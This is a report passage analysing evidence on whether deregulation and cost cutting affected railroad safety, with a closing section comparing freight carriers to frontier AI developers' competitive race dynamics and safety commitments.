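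That comparison is limited, because railroads may take more care with bridges, where a single failure would be so serious. Still, Savage found no strong evidence that the rules of the 1970s had made railroads safer. The federal government told Congress that its safety program had obviously contributed to the improvement, but admitted that nobody could easily prove how much.

### Defective cars and locomotives

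After deregulation, railroads increased their capital spending on track but not on equipment. Equipment spending per train mile, adjusted for inflation, fell during the 1980s and recovered only in the early 1990s. If investment was the main reason railroads became safer, accidents caused by bad track should have fallen faster than accidents caused by defective cars and locomotives.

The railroads' own spending on equipment didn't rise, yet the rate of collisions and derailments caused by defective equipment fell to about a third of its 1981 level by the mid-1990s. Track-caused accidents fell to about a quarter of their 1978 level, only a slightly larger decline over a slightly longer period. The comparison is rough, since Savage measures one rate per train mile and the other per mile of track. Total spending on equipment may have risen, because shippers and leasing companies owned a growing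 share of freight cars, about a quarter in 1980 and almost half in 1996.

Federal inspections do not explain the decline in equipment accidents well either. The number of inspections almost doubled between 1981 and 1983 and then fell nearly to its 1981 level, while the accident rate kept falling. In a 1994 campaign in five southern and southwestern states, FRA inspectors found defects on 10.4 percent of cars. Most of these cars had problems with fittings such as handholds and steps, which matter to workers climbing on a car but have little to do with derailments.

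Switching fell by 45 percent over the same period, which probably explains part of the decline in equipment accidents, because coupling and uncoupling cars can turn a defect into an accident. Better wheels and bearings may explain some of the rest. Equipment accidents fell substantially without a clear increase in either railroad spending or inspections, so some of the decline in track accidents might also have happened without such increases.

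### The estimate that deregulation explains 89 percent

Ellig and McLaughlin tried to resolve the dispute by measuring economic and safety regulation separately. They used RegData, a database that McLaughlin helped to create, which counts how often federal rules use "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required". Software estimates the probability that each part of the federal code applies to railroads. An agency's index for a given year is then

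index = sum over all parts of (probability × number of restrictive words)

A part with 200 such words and a 90 percent probability of applying to railroads adds 180 to the index. FRA's index more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2013.

The study covers the seven current Class I railroads and Conrail from 1978 to 2013, with 274 yearly observations. Ellig and McLaughlin tested how each railroad's accident rate was related to the Staggers Act and to the FRA and ICC indices from two years earlier, controlling for a time trend and, in most versions, the state of the economy. Before the Act, more FRA rules were associated with fewer accidents, and more ICC rules were associated with more accidents. After the Act, additional FRA rules had no detectable relationship with accidents. Ellig and McLaughlin estimate that the Act accounts for about 89 percent of the decline in the accident rate between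 1978 and 2013.

The paper mostly describes these results as associations, but the Mercatus Center's summary for policymakers, *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, says it is clear that economic deregulation improved safety more effectively than safety regulation did.

The first problem with this conclusion is that counting words does not measure enforcement. FRA wrote its track standards in the early 1970s but sharply increased inspections only from 1978, and the extra inspections added no words to the federal code. The model has no other measure of enforcement, so its estimate of the Staggers Act's effect will tend to include any safety gains from those inspections in the 1980s. The index also gives equal weight to a rule about the position of a handhold and a rule about broken rails if they contain the same number of restrictive words.

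The study also has very little data from before the Act. Only about 24 of the 274 observations, covering three years of accidents at eight railroads, come from before 1981. Ellig and McLaughlin count 40 observations with index values from before the Act, because they matched accidents to the rules of two years earlier. But every railroad faces the same federal rules in a given year, so those 40 observations contain only five different values of each index, too few to show reliably how safety rules worked under the old system.

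The 89 percent figure also depends on how the model combines its parts. In the simplest version, the effect of the Act on accidents per hundred million train miles is

effect = −1,873 + 1,139 ÷ n + 1.13 × F − 0.43 × C

Here n is the number of years since the Act, F is FRA's index, and C is the index for the ICC and its successor. Ellig and McLaughlin calculate the effect in 2013 from only the first two terms, which gives about 1,839 fewer accidents per hundred million train miles. The actual decline was 1,934.

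Leaving out the last two terms makes little difference when F is at its lowest value in the data, 1,565, and C is at its highest, 4,556, because the terms then add up to about −190. F and C were probably close to these values around 1980. But at their averages over the whole period, 3,775 and 3,224, the two terms add up to about +2,880, and the full formula implies that the Act raised the accident rate by about 1,000 in the long run.

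That is not believable either. The model produces this result because it assumes that, without the Act, each new FRA rule would have kept preventing accidents at the same pace as before 1981. Under that assumption, the model's baseline railroad would have had a negative number of accidents by 2013. The version behind the 89 percent figure lets each railroad respond differently to the Act but combines the indices in the same way. The percentage therefore seems much more precise than the data can support.

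Ellig and McLaughlin also ran a simpler test using only the three years before and the three years after the Act, and they say it gives similar results. But in the equation they report, the accident rate is 107 lower in 1981 than before the Act, 110 higher in 1982 and 183 higher in 1983. Unless the printed equation leaves out a time trend, these estimates are little evidence of an immediate improvement.

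The main results held up under many other checks, including different ways of counting rules, adjustments for mergers, and using property damage and deaths as outcomes instead of accidents. These checks make it less likely that the results depend on one specification, but they don't add more years of data from before 1981.

Ellig and McLaughlin also tested how the Act might have improved safety. The Act was associated with a lower share of switching miles at every railroad. They found no link between the Act and capital spending on track and structures in their original model, but found one for every railroad after removing the regulation indices. Their evidence that deregulation reduced switching is therefore stronger than their evidence that it increased investment.

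The dispute still affects policy. Stout (2026), in *How the Railway Safety Act Risks Derailing Innovation*, notes that the train accident rate has fallen more than 38 percent further over the past two decades, and warns against new regulation. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) counted more than 3,000 accidents caused by human error and track defects over the previous decade, in which 23 people were killed. They report that railroads are lobbying to weaken the rules on track inspection and repair. Weaker rules would do little harm while railroads are profitable if profits alone keep track in good condition, but accidents would rise if railroads maintain their track partly because inspectors are watching.

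### Injuries to railroad workers

Train accidents cause only a small share of injuries to railroad workers. About 85 percent of worker injuries do not involve a moving train, and many are sprains and bruises from slips, falls and maintenance work. Worker injuries can therefore be used to test, separately from train accidents, whether railroads became safer as their finances improved.

Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, compared injury rates in railroads, trucking and aviation with those in manufacturing from 1973 to 2001. The study counted injuries that kept employees from their normal work, per 100 full-time workers. Comparing each rate with manufacturing helps remove the effect of booms, when employers hire more inexperienced people, and of other changes that made all work safer. Savage then estimated how fast the ratio changed each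 year:

yearly change in log ratio = 0.094 − 0.124 × D

Through 1980, the injury rate in railroad work rose by about 10 percent a year relative to manufacturing, nearly doubling between 1973 and 1980. After deregulation, the relative rate fell by about 3 percent a year. Both regression coefficients are statistically significant. Injuries per ton-mile fell even faster because railroads also needed far fewer workers for each ton-mile. Viscusi's earlier work found no significant effect in the 1980s, but it had only five years of data after the Staggers Act.

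Deregulation had no detectable effect on injury rates in trucking. Trucking companies lost profits that regulation had protected in the same years that railroads' finances recovered, so this result fits the idea that the recovery made railroads safer. Comparing the two industries gives better evidence than the railroad trend alone, because anything that made all freight work safer should have reduced injuries in both.

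However, Savage had only seven yearly changes from before deregulation, and reporting requirements for railroad injuries changed in 1975. In 1998, Savage left injuries out of a chart of long-term trends because of the new requirements. They may have exaggerated the rise in injuries during the 1970s, especially since the death rate among railroad employees started falling in 1973. The size of the reversal after 1980 depends on these earlier figures, though the decline in injuries itself does not. The comparison with manufacturing also cannot separate the effects of better finances from those of stricter railroad inspections.

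### Deaths at crossings and on the tracks

Better track can prevent only a few railroad deaths, because most of the victims are trespassers or people at road crossings. Of the 1,039 people who died in railroad accidents in 1996, only 20 died in collisions and derailments. If the train accident rate had still been four times as high, and deaths had risen in proportion, about 60 more people would have died that year. Having fewer train accidents also reduced damage, delays and chemical spills, so counting only deaths greatly understates the benefit.

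Deaths at crossings fell mostly for other reasons. Deaths per vehicle on the road had been dropping rapidly since 1967, well before deregulation. From 1973 the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of improvements such as flashing lights and gates. In 1996 a vehicle was about four times as likely to be in a fatal collision at a crossing with only signs as at one with lights, gates or another active warning. The Staggers Act probably helped a little, because railroads closed some crossings when they abandoned lines.

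Trespassers have benefited much less. Their deaths per capita leveled off after 1975, and by 1997 they exceeded deaths at crossings. Most of those killed are adult men, many of them very drunk, and some are probably suicides. A railroad's profits and the condition of its rails probably make little difference to their risk.

Clarke and Loeb (2005) modeled three groups of railroad deaths: trespassers, people at crossings, and passengers and employees. They estimated the three models together, which takes into account that an unusual year for one group may be unusual for the others. They found that deregulation had not contributed to deaths, that spending on safety reduced them, and that alcohol consumption increased deaths among trespassers and among passengers and employees.

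The study is useful evidence against the fear that deregulation would kill people. It is much weaker evidence on whether deregulation prevented derailments, since more than nine-tenths of the deaths involve trespassers or crossings. Deregulation may also have saved lives by increasing spending on safety. If the models held that spending constant, their estimates of the Staggers Act's effect would leave out any lives saved this way.

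### Rail reform in Britain and Japan

Other countries reorganized their railroads without starting from the American combination of bankrupt private companies and neglected track. Japan split up its national railway in 1987 and later sold the largest parts to investors. Britain privatized its railway in the mid-1990s and, unlike the United States, put the track and the trains under different companies.

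Many people in Britain blamed privatization for a series of fatal crashes. In one of them, at Hatfield in 2000, a rail broke under an express train, killing four people. The track's owner had known the rail was bad but had not replaced it. Profit-seeking companies can evidently neglect track even when they are far richer than American railroads were in the 1960s.

But a few terrible crashes are a poor guide to the overall trend. Andrew Evans compared Britain's safety record after privatization with predictions from earlier trends and found no evidence that safety had worsened. He later reached a similar conclusion about Japan, even though a speeding commuter train derailed at Amagasaki in 2005, killing 107 people. Ellig and McLaughlin cite the British study among several that found economic reform either improved railroad safety or made no difference.

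Neither country is a good test of the American explanation, because both had state-owned railways that mainly carried passengers, whereas the United States removed price controls to rescue failing freight companies. Britain also tightened some safety requirements as it privatized. Before taking over services, private operators had to identify their main risks, estimate how likely and how serious each one was, and explain how they would reduce those that were too high. As in American trucking, the government changed the economic and safety rules at about the same time, so the good record after privatization does not show how competition would have affected safety without the new checks.

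## Cost cutting at profitable railroads

Union Pacific was in no danger of bankruptcy in 1997. It had bought a rival, the Southern Pacific, the year before, and that summer it wanted to show stockholders that the purchase was saving money. According to Savage, the cost cutting led to worse service and more crashes. Shippers and the press soon found out, and customers and the government reacted in ways that forced the railroad to improve.

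Savage uses this as an example of a company cutting corners to raise its share price. But combining two large railroads is difficult even without cost cutting, and Savage gives no figures to separate the two causes. The quick correction is also only partly reassuring, because customers could see that their freight was late but might not have noticed for years if Union Pacific had saved money only on safety.

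Since about 2010, most of the largest American railroads have cut costs while earning high profits. The overall accident rate has fallen unevenly, but derailments caused by how crews assemble and drive trains became more common around 2020, after several railroads started running longer trains. Good finances alone probably don't keep a railroad safe, but there is little firm evidence that the recent cuts made railroads much more dangerous.

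### Precision scheduled railroading

Many of the recent cuts are part of a strategy called precision scheduled railroading (PSR). Trains run on fixed schedules instead of waiting for enough cars to fill them, and the railroad tries to carry the same freight with fewer trains, locomotives, yards and workers. Canadian National adopted PSR in 1998. Canadian Pacific, CSX, Union Pacific, Kansas City Southern and Norfolk Southern followed between 2012 and 2019, leaving BNSF the only Class I railroad without it.

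Some railroads aimed for an operating ratio (operating expenses as a share of revenue) of 60 percent. GAO's *Freight Rail* (2022) found that the Class I average fell from 73 percent in 2011 to 62 percent in 2021. Over the same period, these railroads cut their workforce by 28 percent, while ton-miles of freight fell by 11 percent. Freight moved per employee therefore rose by about 24 percent. The number of workers maintaining cars and locomotives fell by 40 percent, train crews by 27 percent and track workers by 22 percent.

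PSR does not explain all of these cuts. BNSF reduced its workforce by 9 percent without adopting PSR, and CSX started cutting two years before adopting it. Railroads may also need fewer mechanics because shippers own and maintain more of the cars.

The argument that owners close to bankruptcy have little to lose does not apply to companies this profitable. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Truck and Train Safety* says railroads also have good reason to prevent accidents because they own their track and are liable for accidents on it. But managers may cut maintenance if investors judge them on this year's operating ratio, and FRA officials told GAO that defects may take time to become bad enough to cause an accident.

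### Inspections, fatigue and training

Before a freight train leaves, someone has to check each car for defects such as cracked wheels. Under federal rules, this person must know how to inspect cars but doesn't have to be a mechanic. Workers and federal inspectors told GAO that railroads with fewer mechanics regularly had conductors do the checks, and that conductors may miss more problems. They also said staff had too little time to inspect long trains properly. Some inspectors had seen more broken wheels and other defects in certain places.

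Union representatives said the remaining staff worked longer hours and were more tired. FRA recorded 60 percent more violations of working-hour limits in 2021 than in 2011, but part of the increase may have come from employees complaining more often. One union representative said a railroad had cut classroom training for new engineers and conductors from 18 weeks to 6.

These interviews identify plausible dangers but can't show how common they are. GAO did not choose a representative sample, and unions have an interest in preventing job cuts. The railroads, which have the opposite interest, generally said the changes had improved safety or made no difference. One acknowledged that its derailments had increased when it first adopted PSR, but said its record later became better than before.

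FRA found no statistically significant relationship between when railroads adopted PSR and how many accidents they had. It called the data inconclusive, partly because of pandemic disruption. Four of the six railroads did not adopt PSR until 2017 to 2019, and GAO's data ended in 2021, so a modest or delayed effect would have been easy to miss.

### Why long trains are harder to handle

Michigan Public's *Railroads cut costs, prioritize speed and efficiency over safety* (2023) describes a ProPublica investigation, which concluded that PSR puts profits ahead of safety. One of ProPublica's reporters said that trains were now two or even three miles long. However, the median Class I train in 2023 was 5,300 feet long, or about a mile, and fewer than 1 percent were longer than 14,000 feet, or about 2.7 miles. Trains' *Derailment risk rises with the number of cars in a freight train* reports these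 figures from the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the railroads' trade group.

The danger comes from cars pushing and pulling on one another, as the National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024) explains. When locomotives pull hard around a curve, the train tends to straighten and can drag a car off the rails toward the inside of the curve. When the front of the train slows first, the cars behind push forward and can force a car sideways. Air brakes add to the problem because the signal to brake travels from car to car as a change in air pressure, which takes several seconds to reach the end of a long train.

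These forces are easiest to manage in unit trains, because the cars are all alike. Manifest trains, which carry mixed freight, combine heavy, light and empty cars, so a badly placed car can cause a derailment. Between 1996 and 2018, manifest trains derailed on main lines 40 percent more often per ton-mile than loaded unit trains. Their rate of derailments from human error was more than four times as high. These figures compare types of train rather than lengths, but they suggest that handling greatly affects the risk of derailment.

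Railroads can reduce the forces by placing additional locomotives in the middle or at the end of a train. *FRA Finalizes New Research Reports* describes tests in which long trains with locomotives only at the front braked slightly more slowly and were more likely to release their brakes unintentionally. Spreading the locomotives out improved braking.

### Whether longer trains cause more derailments

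Railroads argue that longer trains make the system safer because fewer trains have to run. Schafer and Barkan, in *Relationship between train length and accident causes and rates* (2008), reached the same conclusion by separating accidents that depend on the number of trains from those that depend on the number of cars:

accidents = a × train miles + b × car miles

Here a covers causes such as a crew missing a signal, and b covers causes such as a broken wheel. Suppose a is 1 accident per million train miles, b is 0.02 per million car miles, and the freight requires 100 million car miles. With 50-car trains, the railroad runs 2 million train miles and has 2 + 2 = 4 accidents. With 100-car trains, it runs 1 million train miles and has 1 + 2 = 3 accidents.

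The longer trains prevent a quarter of the accidents, but the accident rate rises from 2 to 3 per million train miles because train miles fall by half. Accidents per train mile, the usual rate, can make longer trains look more dangerous even when they prevent accidents. Accidents per car mile or ton-mile are better for comparing periods when trains had different lengths.

This calculation assumes that b stays the same. If longer trains are harder to handle, each car mile becomes more dangerous, and total accidents could rise.

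Madsen, Dillon and colleagues analyzed data from 2013 to 2022 in *The Relationship between Freight Train Length and the Risk of Derailment*. They knew the lengths of trains that had derailed but not of those that hadn't, so they used trains from about 1,600 collisions in which drivers had tried to beat a train across a road crossing. Drivers can rarely see how long an approaching train is, so these trains should be a fairly random sample of local traffic. They compared them with the trains in about 1,070 main-line derailments in the same counties and years.

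They estimate that replacing 50-car trains with half as many 100-car trains raises the overall odds of a derailment by 11 percent. With 200-car trains, the increase is 24 percent. In their model, the overall odds relative to 50-car trains are

relative odds = (n ÷ 50)^1.15 × (50 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of cars. The first factor is the odds for a single train, and the second accounts for running fewer trains. For 100-car trains, the product is 2.22 × 0.5 = 1.11.

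Madsen and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of 10 to 12 percent for this increase, which seems far too narrow. The exponent of 1.15 has a standard error of 0.10, so its interval runs from about 0.95 to 1.35, which corresponds to odds between 3 percent lower and 27 percent higher. The study is good evidence that a longer train is more likely to derail than a shorter one, but weak evidence that running fewer, longer trains increases total derailments.

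The National Academies committee looked only at main-line derailments caused by how crews assembled or handled the train. At the four largest Class I railroads, the rate of these derailments rose from about 0.005 per billion gross ton-miles in 2018 to 0.018 in 2020. Longer trains do not distort this rate, because it is based on the weight moved.

The committee found that, at each railroad, these derailments were more common in years with longer trains. Norfolk Southern had 11 of the 16 highest yearly rates. BNSF showed the same pattern without adopting precision scheduled railroading (PSR), which suggests that train length matters more than the rest of that strategy.

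The timing fits less well with the idea that longer trains derail more often. The derailment rate peaked in 2020, when the average long-distance train had about 72 cars, and fell in 2021, when the average was about 90. The committee's statistical test may also be weaker than it looks, because the equation given for its combined chart has no constant term. If the committee forced its lines through zero, the very small p-values would mostly be evidence that derailment rates are above zero, not that they rise with train length.

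The committee wanted to match derailments to detailed data on train lengths, but the conditions for using the railroads' data included heavy aggregation and advance approval of the committee's methods, which National Academies says ruled out the analysis. AAR replied that railroads had provided substantial data, and that the study had no data showing that manifest trains longer than 7,500 feet were more dangerous. The second point is less convincing because the railroads had not released the data needed to test it.

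Research cited by the committee found that more cars tend to leave the track when a longer train derails, which makes a chemical spill more likely. Running fewer, longer trains could therefore reduce the number of derailments without reducing the harm.

### The accident record since 2010

Between 2008 and 2017, train accidents per million train miles fell by 14 percent, according to Railway Age, while average train length rose by about 25 percent at two large railroads. Longer trains tend to raise this rate, so accidents per ton of freight probably fell by more.

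Progress then became less steady. The derailment rate for all railroads rose by 5 percent in 2022, according to AAR (2023). A year after the East Palestine derailment, Insurance Journal (2024) quoted Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg saying that progress had "plateaued". In 2025 the overall accident rate fell by 14 percent, to about 40 percent below its 2005 level, according to AAR's *Safety Record Fact Sheet* (2026), which uses FRA data. The rate must have been about 30 percent below its 2005 level in 2024, so about a quarter of the improvement since 2005 came in 2025.

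Most of the 2025 improvement happened in yards and on other side tracks. Main-line accidents fell by only 2.8 percent across the industry and 6.1 percent at Class I railroads. Trains in yards move at about five miles per hour, and their derailments rarely hurt anyone. Madsen and colleagues found that 2,906 of the roughly 14,000 derailments from 2013 to 2022 involved freight trains on main lines.

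The two rates had also moved in opposite directions in 2023. AAR's *FRA 2023 Data Affirms Rail's Strong, Sustained Safety Record* reports that Class I yard accidents per mile of yard switching fell by 11 percent, after rising in 2022, while the main-line rate rose slightly.

The size of the main-line increase is unclear. AAR had put the 2022 rate at 49 percent below the 2000 level, and it put the 2023 rate at 42 percent below that level. Taken literally, these figures imply an increase of about 14 percent, which is more than slight. Revisions may explain the discrepancy, since railroads have five years to correct their accident reports.

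Inflation probably also made the record look somewhat worse in 2022 and 2023, because FRA's yearly increases in the damage threshold lag behind prices (AAR, *FRA Media Guide*, 2024). But this doesn't explain the increase in handling derailments, which came earlier.

The accident rate fell, but it might have fallen further without the staff cuts. Part of the decline could have come from positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain collisions and derailments caused by excessive speed. The largest railroads had to install it by the end of 2020.

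### East Palestine

On February 3, 2023, 38 cars of a 151-car Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Hazardous chemicals escaped, and more than 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, concluded in 2024 that a wheel bearing had overheated and failed, causing an axle to break. A trackside detector about 20 miles earlier had recorded the bearing warming up, but its temperature was still too low to trigger an order to stop. The next detector sounded an alarm too late to prevent the derailment.

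The Board did not name staffing or train length as a cause of the derailment. Norfolk Southern had cut its workforce by 39 percent since 2011 and had a poor record on derailments caused by train handling, which seemed to support the case against PSR, but this derailment was caused by a failed bearing. Splitting the train in two would have left the same bad bearing on one of the halves, though fewer cars might have derailed.

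The distance between detectors is better evidence that spending matters. No federal rule required the detectors, so each railroad decided how many to install, and a closer one might have caught the failing bearing in time. But this doesn't show that investor pressure caused the accident. That would take evidence that Norfolk Southern had rejected additional detectors to save money, or had skipped an inspection that would have found the problem. Even a careful visual inspection can miss damage inside a bearing.

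### Whether mergers make railroads safer

If competition leads railroads to skimp on safety, mergers might reduce accidents. Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal, in *Safety in Numbers?*, examined accidents in each state from 1975 to 2016. They measured market concentration by squaring each railroad's percentage share of the miles run in a state and adding the results, so two equal railroads score half as high as a monopoly. They estimate that a 1 percent increase in concentration reduces accidents by about 0.4 percent.

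The estimate is fragile. Shashoua and colleagues did not know how many miles each railroad ran in each state, so they divided its national mileage equally among the states it served. When they looked only at Class I railroads, more concentration went with more accidents, the reverse of their main result. They consider the Class I result misleading because it leaves out smaller railroads, but mergers between Class I railroads are the most likely to matter nationally. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

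They also tried to explain how concentration reduces accidents, attributing 67 percent of the effect to capital spending, 78 percent to fewer employee hours and 68 percent to less switching. These shares add up to more than 200 percent, so the explanations must overlap. This part of the analysis doesn't control for individual years, so it may only reflect that railroads merged, cut staff and became safer over the same decades.

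In July 2025, Union Pacific agreed to buy Norfolk Southern, a deal that needed approval from the Surface Transportation Board. The concentration study provides little evidence about the deal because Union Pacific operates mainly in the West and Norfolk Southern in the East, so combining them would barely change concentration within most states.

The better safety argument for the merger is that fewer cars would have to change railroads on cross-country trips. This would reduce switching, whose decline helped make railroads safer after 1980. The benefit would depend on how many cars could skip a yard, since a single railroad may still have to sort cars into different trains.

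The argument against the merger is that Union Pacific might repeat the mistakes of 1997. A company that has promised investors savings may cut staff before it has learned to run the combined network, and may lengthen its trains to save more. Since 2002, federal rules have required railroads planning a large merger to give FRA a plan for combining their operations safely. Such a plan could help prevent confusion in the first months but would be less useful against maintenance cuts whose effects take years to appear.

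## Comparing trucking and railroads with frontier AI developers

Several economists and lawyers argue that competition leads frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to neglect safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns of a race to the bottom and quotes the concern in OpenAI's charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". These arguments rest on economic models and the companies' incentives, and the comparison with freight carriers is this report's own.

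Trucks and trains became safer as competition grew, but the same may not hold for AI, where "deregulation" often means something different. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the word for removing safety oversight in order to win a technological race with another country. In 2025, for example, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the ban never became law. Abiri thinks such policies fail to achieve even their own goal, partly because technical leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

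Congress left the safety rules for trucking and railroads in force in 1980 and later tightened those for trucks, so the 1980 acts are not evidence for policies that remove or forgo safety rules. AI developers have never been under economic regulation and can set their own prices and enter any market, as truckers could after 1980. But no safety agency oversees them as agencies oversaw truckers and railroads.

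### How AI developers differ from carriers

| Feature | Trucking after 1980 | Railroads after 1980 | Frontier AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Thin margins, frequent failures | Low profits that slowly recovered | Very large budgets, from investors or from other businesses |
| Reward for being first | Small | Small | Possibly enormous |
| Serious accidents | Thousands a year | Thousands a year | No catastrophe yet; smaller failures are common but hard to count |
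| Who is harmed | Mostly other road users | Mostly trespassers and people at crossings | Users, bystanders and, at worst, everyone |
| Liability and insurance | Compulsory insurance with a low minimum | Large companies that can pay for most accidents | Large companies that could not pay for a catastrophe |
| Entry | Cheap | Very hard | Expensive |
| Federal safety regulator | Yes | Yes | None with similar powers |

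Lack of money is probably not the main danger at most frontier developers. Google and Meta can pay for AI research from their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors, who might leave if a company fell behind, so these two developers may feel some of the pressure that a struggling carrier does. But the industry is not short of money in the way that carriers that put off repairs were. Felstead cites a report that Meta offered one Apple employee more than $200 million to switch jobs.

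Research on airlines also suggests that weak finances affect safety less at large companies. Nancy Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 scheduled airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins the year before. According to Savage's *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (1999), Rose estimated that an airline whose margin was one standard deviation below average had a 7.5 percent higher accident rate. The link held only for small and medium-sized airlines, and the overall estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. About three-quarters of the data came from before airline deregulation in 1978, so the result may partly reflect richer airlines buying safer jets sooner. Rose also found that less profitable small and medium-sized airlines had more incidents that were dangerous but fell short of accidents from 1981 to 1986.

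Savage suggests that financial trouble might not cause more accidents right away, because an airline near bankruptcy may still have the well-trained pilots and well-kept aircraft it paid for in better years. Similarly, an AI developer that cuts safety research could rely on its earlier work for a while, though perhaps not for long if each new model brings new problems.

Even a very large AI developer can have too few assets to cover its liability for a catastrophe. If a developer is worth $500 billion and a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, the company can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has the same poor incentives as a trucking firm that can't pay for a crash. Compulsory insurance would not help much, because no insurer could pay $5 trillion either.

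Liability might still work indirectly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. It argues that well-designed liability would deter companies from releasing unsafe systems even when the worst outcome is human extinction, because moderate and extreme disasters come from the same failure, an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A company that prevents the disasters it could be made to pay for would also prevent some of the extreme ones. The argument fails if the worst disasters have different causes.

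The small number of frontier developers should make oversight easier than in trucking, which has always had too many firms for its inspectors. Airline oversight also suffered when new companies arrived, as federal safety inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985. A government could afford to put several full-time inspectors inside every frontier developer, if it had the legal power and could find people with the skills.

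### Why more competitors might mean less safety

A trucker who delivers a load an hour early doesn't win the freight market for good, but many people in AI think the first company to build AGI might win something like a permanent advantage. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) starts from this belief and from the possibility that an unsafe AGI would cause a catastrophe.

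In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

A much simpler model than theirs shows why firms might choose too much speed. Suppose each firm has the same resources and puts a share x into speed. Its expected payoff, as a fraction of the prize, is

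payoff = (x ÷ total speed of all firms) × (1 − x)

The first factor is the firm's chance of finishing first, and the second is the chance that its system turns out to be safe. If two firms each put 20 percent of their resources into speed, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the prize. If one of them moves to 30 percent, its payoff rises to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it has a reason to speed up, and the other firm then has a reason to follow. They stop when both put a third into speed, and each can then expect only 0.33 of the prize.

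A firm has more reason to spend on speed when it has more rivals. In this simple model, spending 10 percent more on speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 5 percent against one equal rival and by about 8 percent against five. The firm gives up the same amount of safety in both cases, so the share of spending that goes to speed rises from 33 percent with two firms to 40 percent with three and 45 percent with six.

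Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms in the model, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet on average. In a summary from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it had left the race, so it may as well try to win.

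The result depends heavily on the prize for being first. If the three firms in the simple model shared half of the prize equally and only the other half went to the winner, each would put 25 percent into speed instead of 40. The result also depends on safety taking resources away from speed. Developers have a commercial reason to do safety work that improves their product, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, just as some shippers paid more for better carriers. But a customer who wants a reliable model has little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people.

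This mechanism differs from the bankruptcy argument, in which an almost bankrupt carrier cuts maintenance because it has little left to lose. An AI developer in a race may cut safety because it has so much to gain, even if it has billions of dollars in the bank. More money helped railroads repair their track, but in the Chicago model, more resources for each firm make AI safer only when there are few firms, and raise the risk when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Union Pacific's troubles in 1997 are probably the closest case in freight, since the railroad was profitable and was trying to impress investors.

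### Whether safety rules would be enough

Congress responded to fears about truckers with safety rules instead of bringing back economic regulation, and crash rates kept falling. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason why this approach might work less well for AI. In Gan's model, moving fast is itself dangerous because safety researchers have less time to learn before each more capable system arrives.

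Gan considers three developers during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. It slows down by one more month only if this reduces a measure of cumulative risk by at least

N × r + k × (N − 1) × p

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, k = 7.5 percent and p = 0.5, the reduction needed to justify the delay is about 8.3 percent. If one rule set the pace for all three developers, none could gain a lead by speeding up, and a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough.

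The racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, without limiting speed, lowers the chance only from 75 to 54 percent, partly because the developers respond by racing harder. Speeding violations similarly rose after trucks got electronic logs.

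These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose k so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. Gan therefore assumed an intense race and worked out what would have to drive it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, which could make developers care more about reliability.

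The two models also give different results when only one company slows down. The Chicago researchers expect its competitors to slow down as well. In Gan's model, if one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. This achieves about 27 percent of the risk reduction that a rule for everyone would. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one company could lead its rivals to speed up.

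Speed limits and limits on driving hours restrict the pace of all trucking companies. A carrier that obeys them loses little business as long as its competitors have to obey them too. If Gan is right that speed is dangerous in itself, these limits may be a better precedent for AI than audits.

### What developers have done

There are signs that competition has weakened safety work. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate protections ready. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan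 told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to be bound by such a promise while competitors kept going.

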